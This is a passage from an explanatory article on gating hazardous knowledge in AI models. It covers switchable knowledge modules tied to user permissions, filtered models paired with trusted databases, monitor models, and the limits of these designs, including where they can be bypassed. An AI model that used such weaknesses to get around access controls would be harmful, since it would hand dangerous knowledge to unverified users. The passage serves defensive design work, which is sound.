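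A company could enforce such rules with separate models, with a classifier that checks answers, or with modules inside one model. Wybitul suggests building the modules by combining gradient routing with UNDO, the method of distilling an unlearned model into a damaged copy. The model would switch on its virology module when a task required virology knowledge, and switching it on would trigger a check of the user's permission. An attacker who kept the module off would also lose the knowledge. Nobody has tested this combination, though GRAM already provides modules that a company could switch on for only some users.

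O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement that uses their filtered models' ability to learn from the prompt. A company could keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights and give trusted users a database that the model can consult. Both arrangements let a company serve a vaccine laboratory without offering the same help to the public. A company could also keep the knowledge available to a model that monitors conversations, which would avoid some of the blind spots that removal creates.

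Verification links people's identities to their questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Some legitimate researchers live in countries that don't issue the required certificates. A verified user can still misuse an answer or pass it on.

A switch's precision is also limited by how well harmful knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge. Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs. If an ability to find software flaws depends on the same weights as ordinary programming, a company can't switch it off for one customer without making the model worse at programming. A downloaded model can't offer different access to different users, because the developer has to delete the module before publishing the weights.
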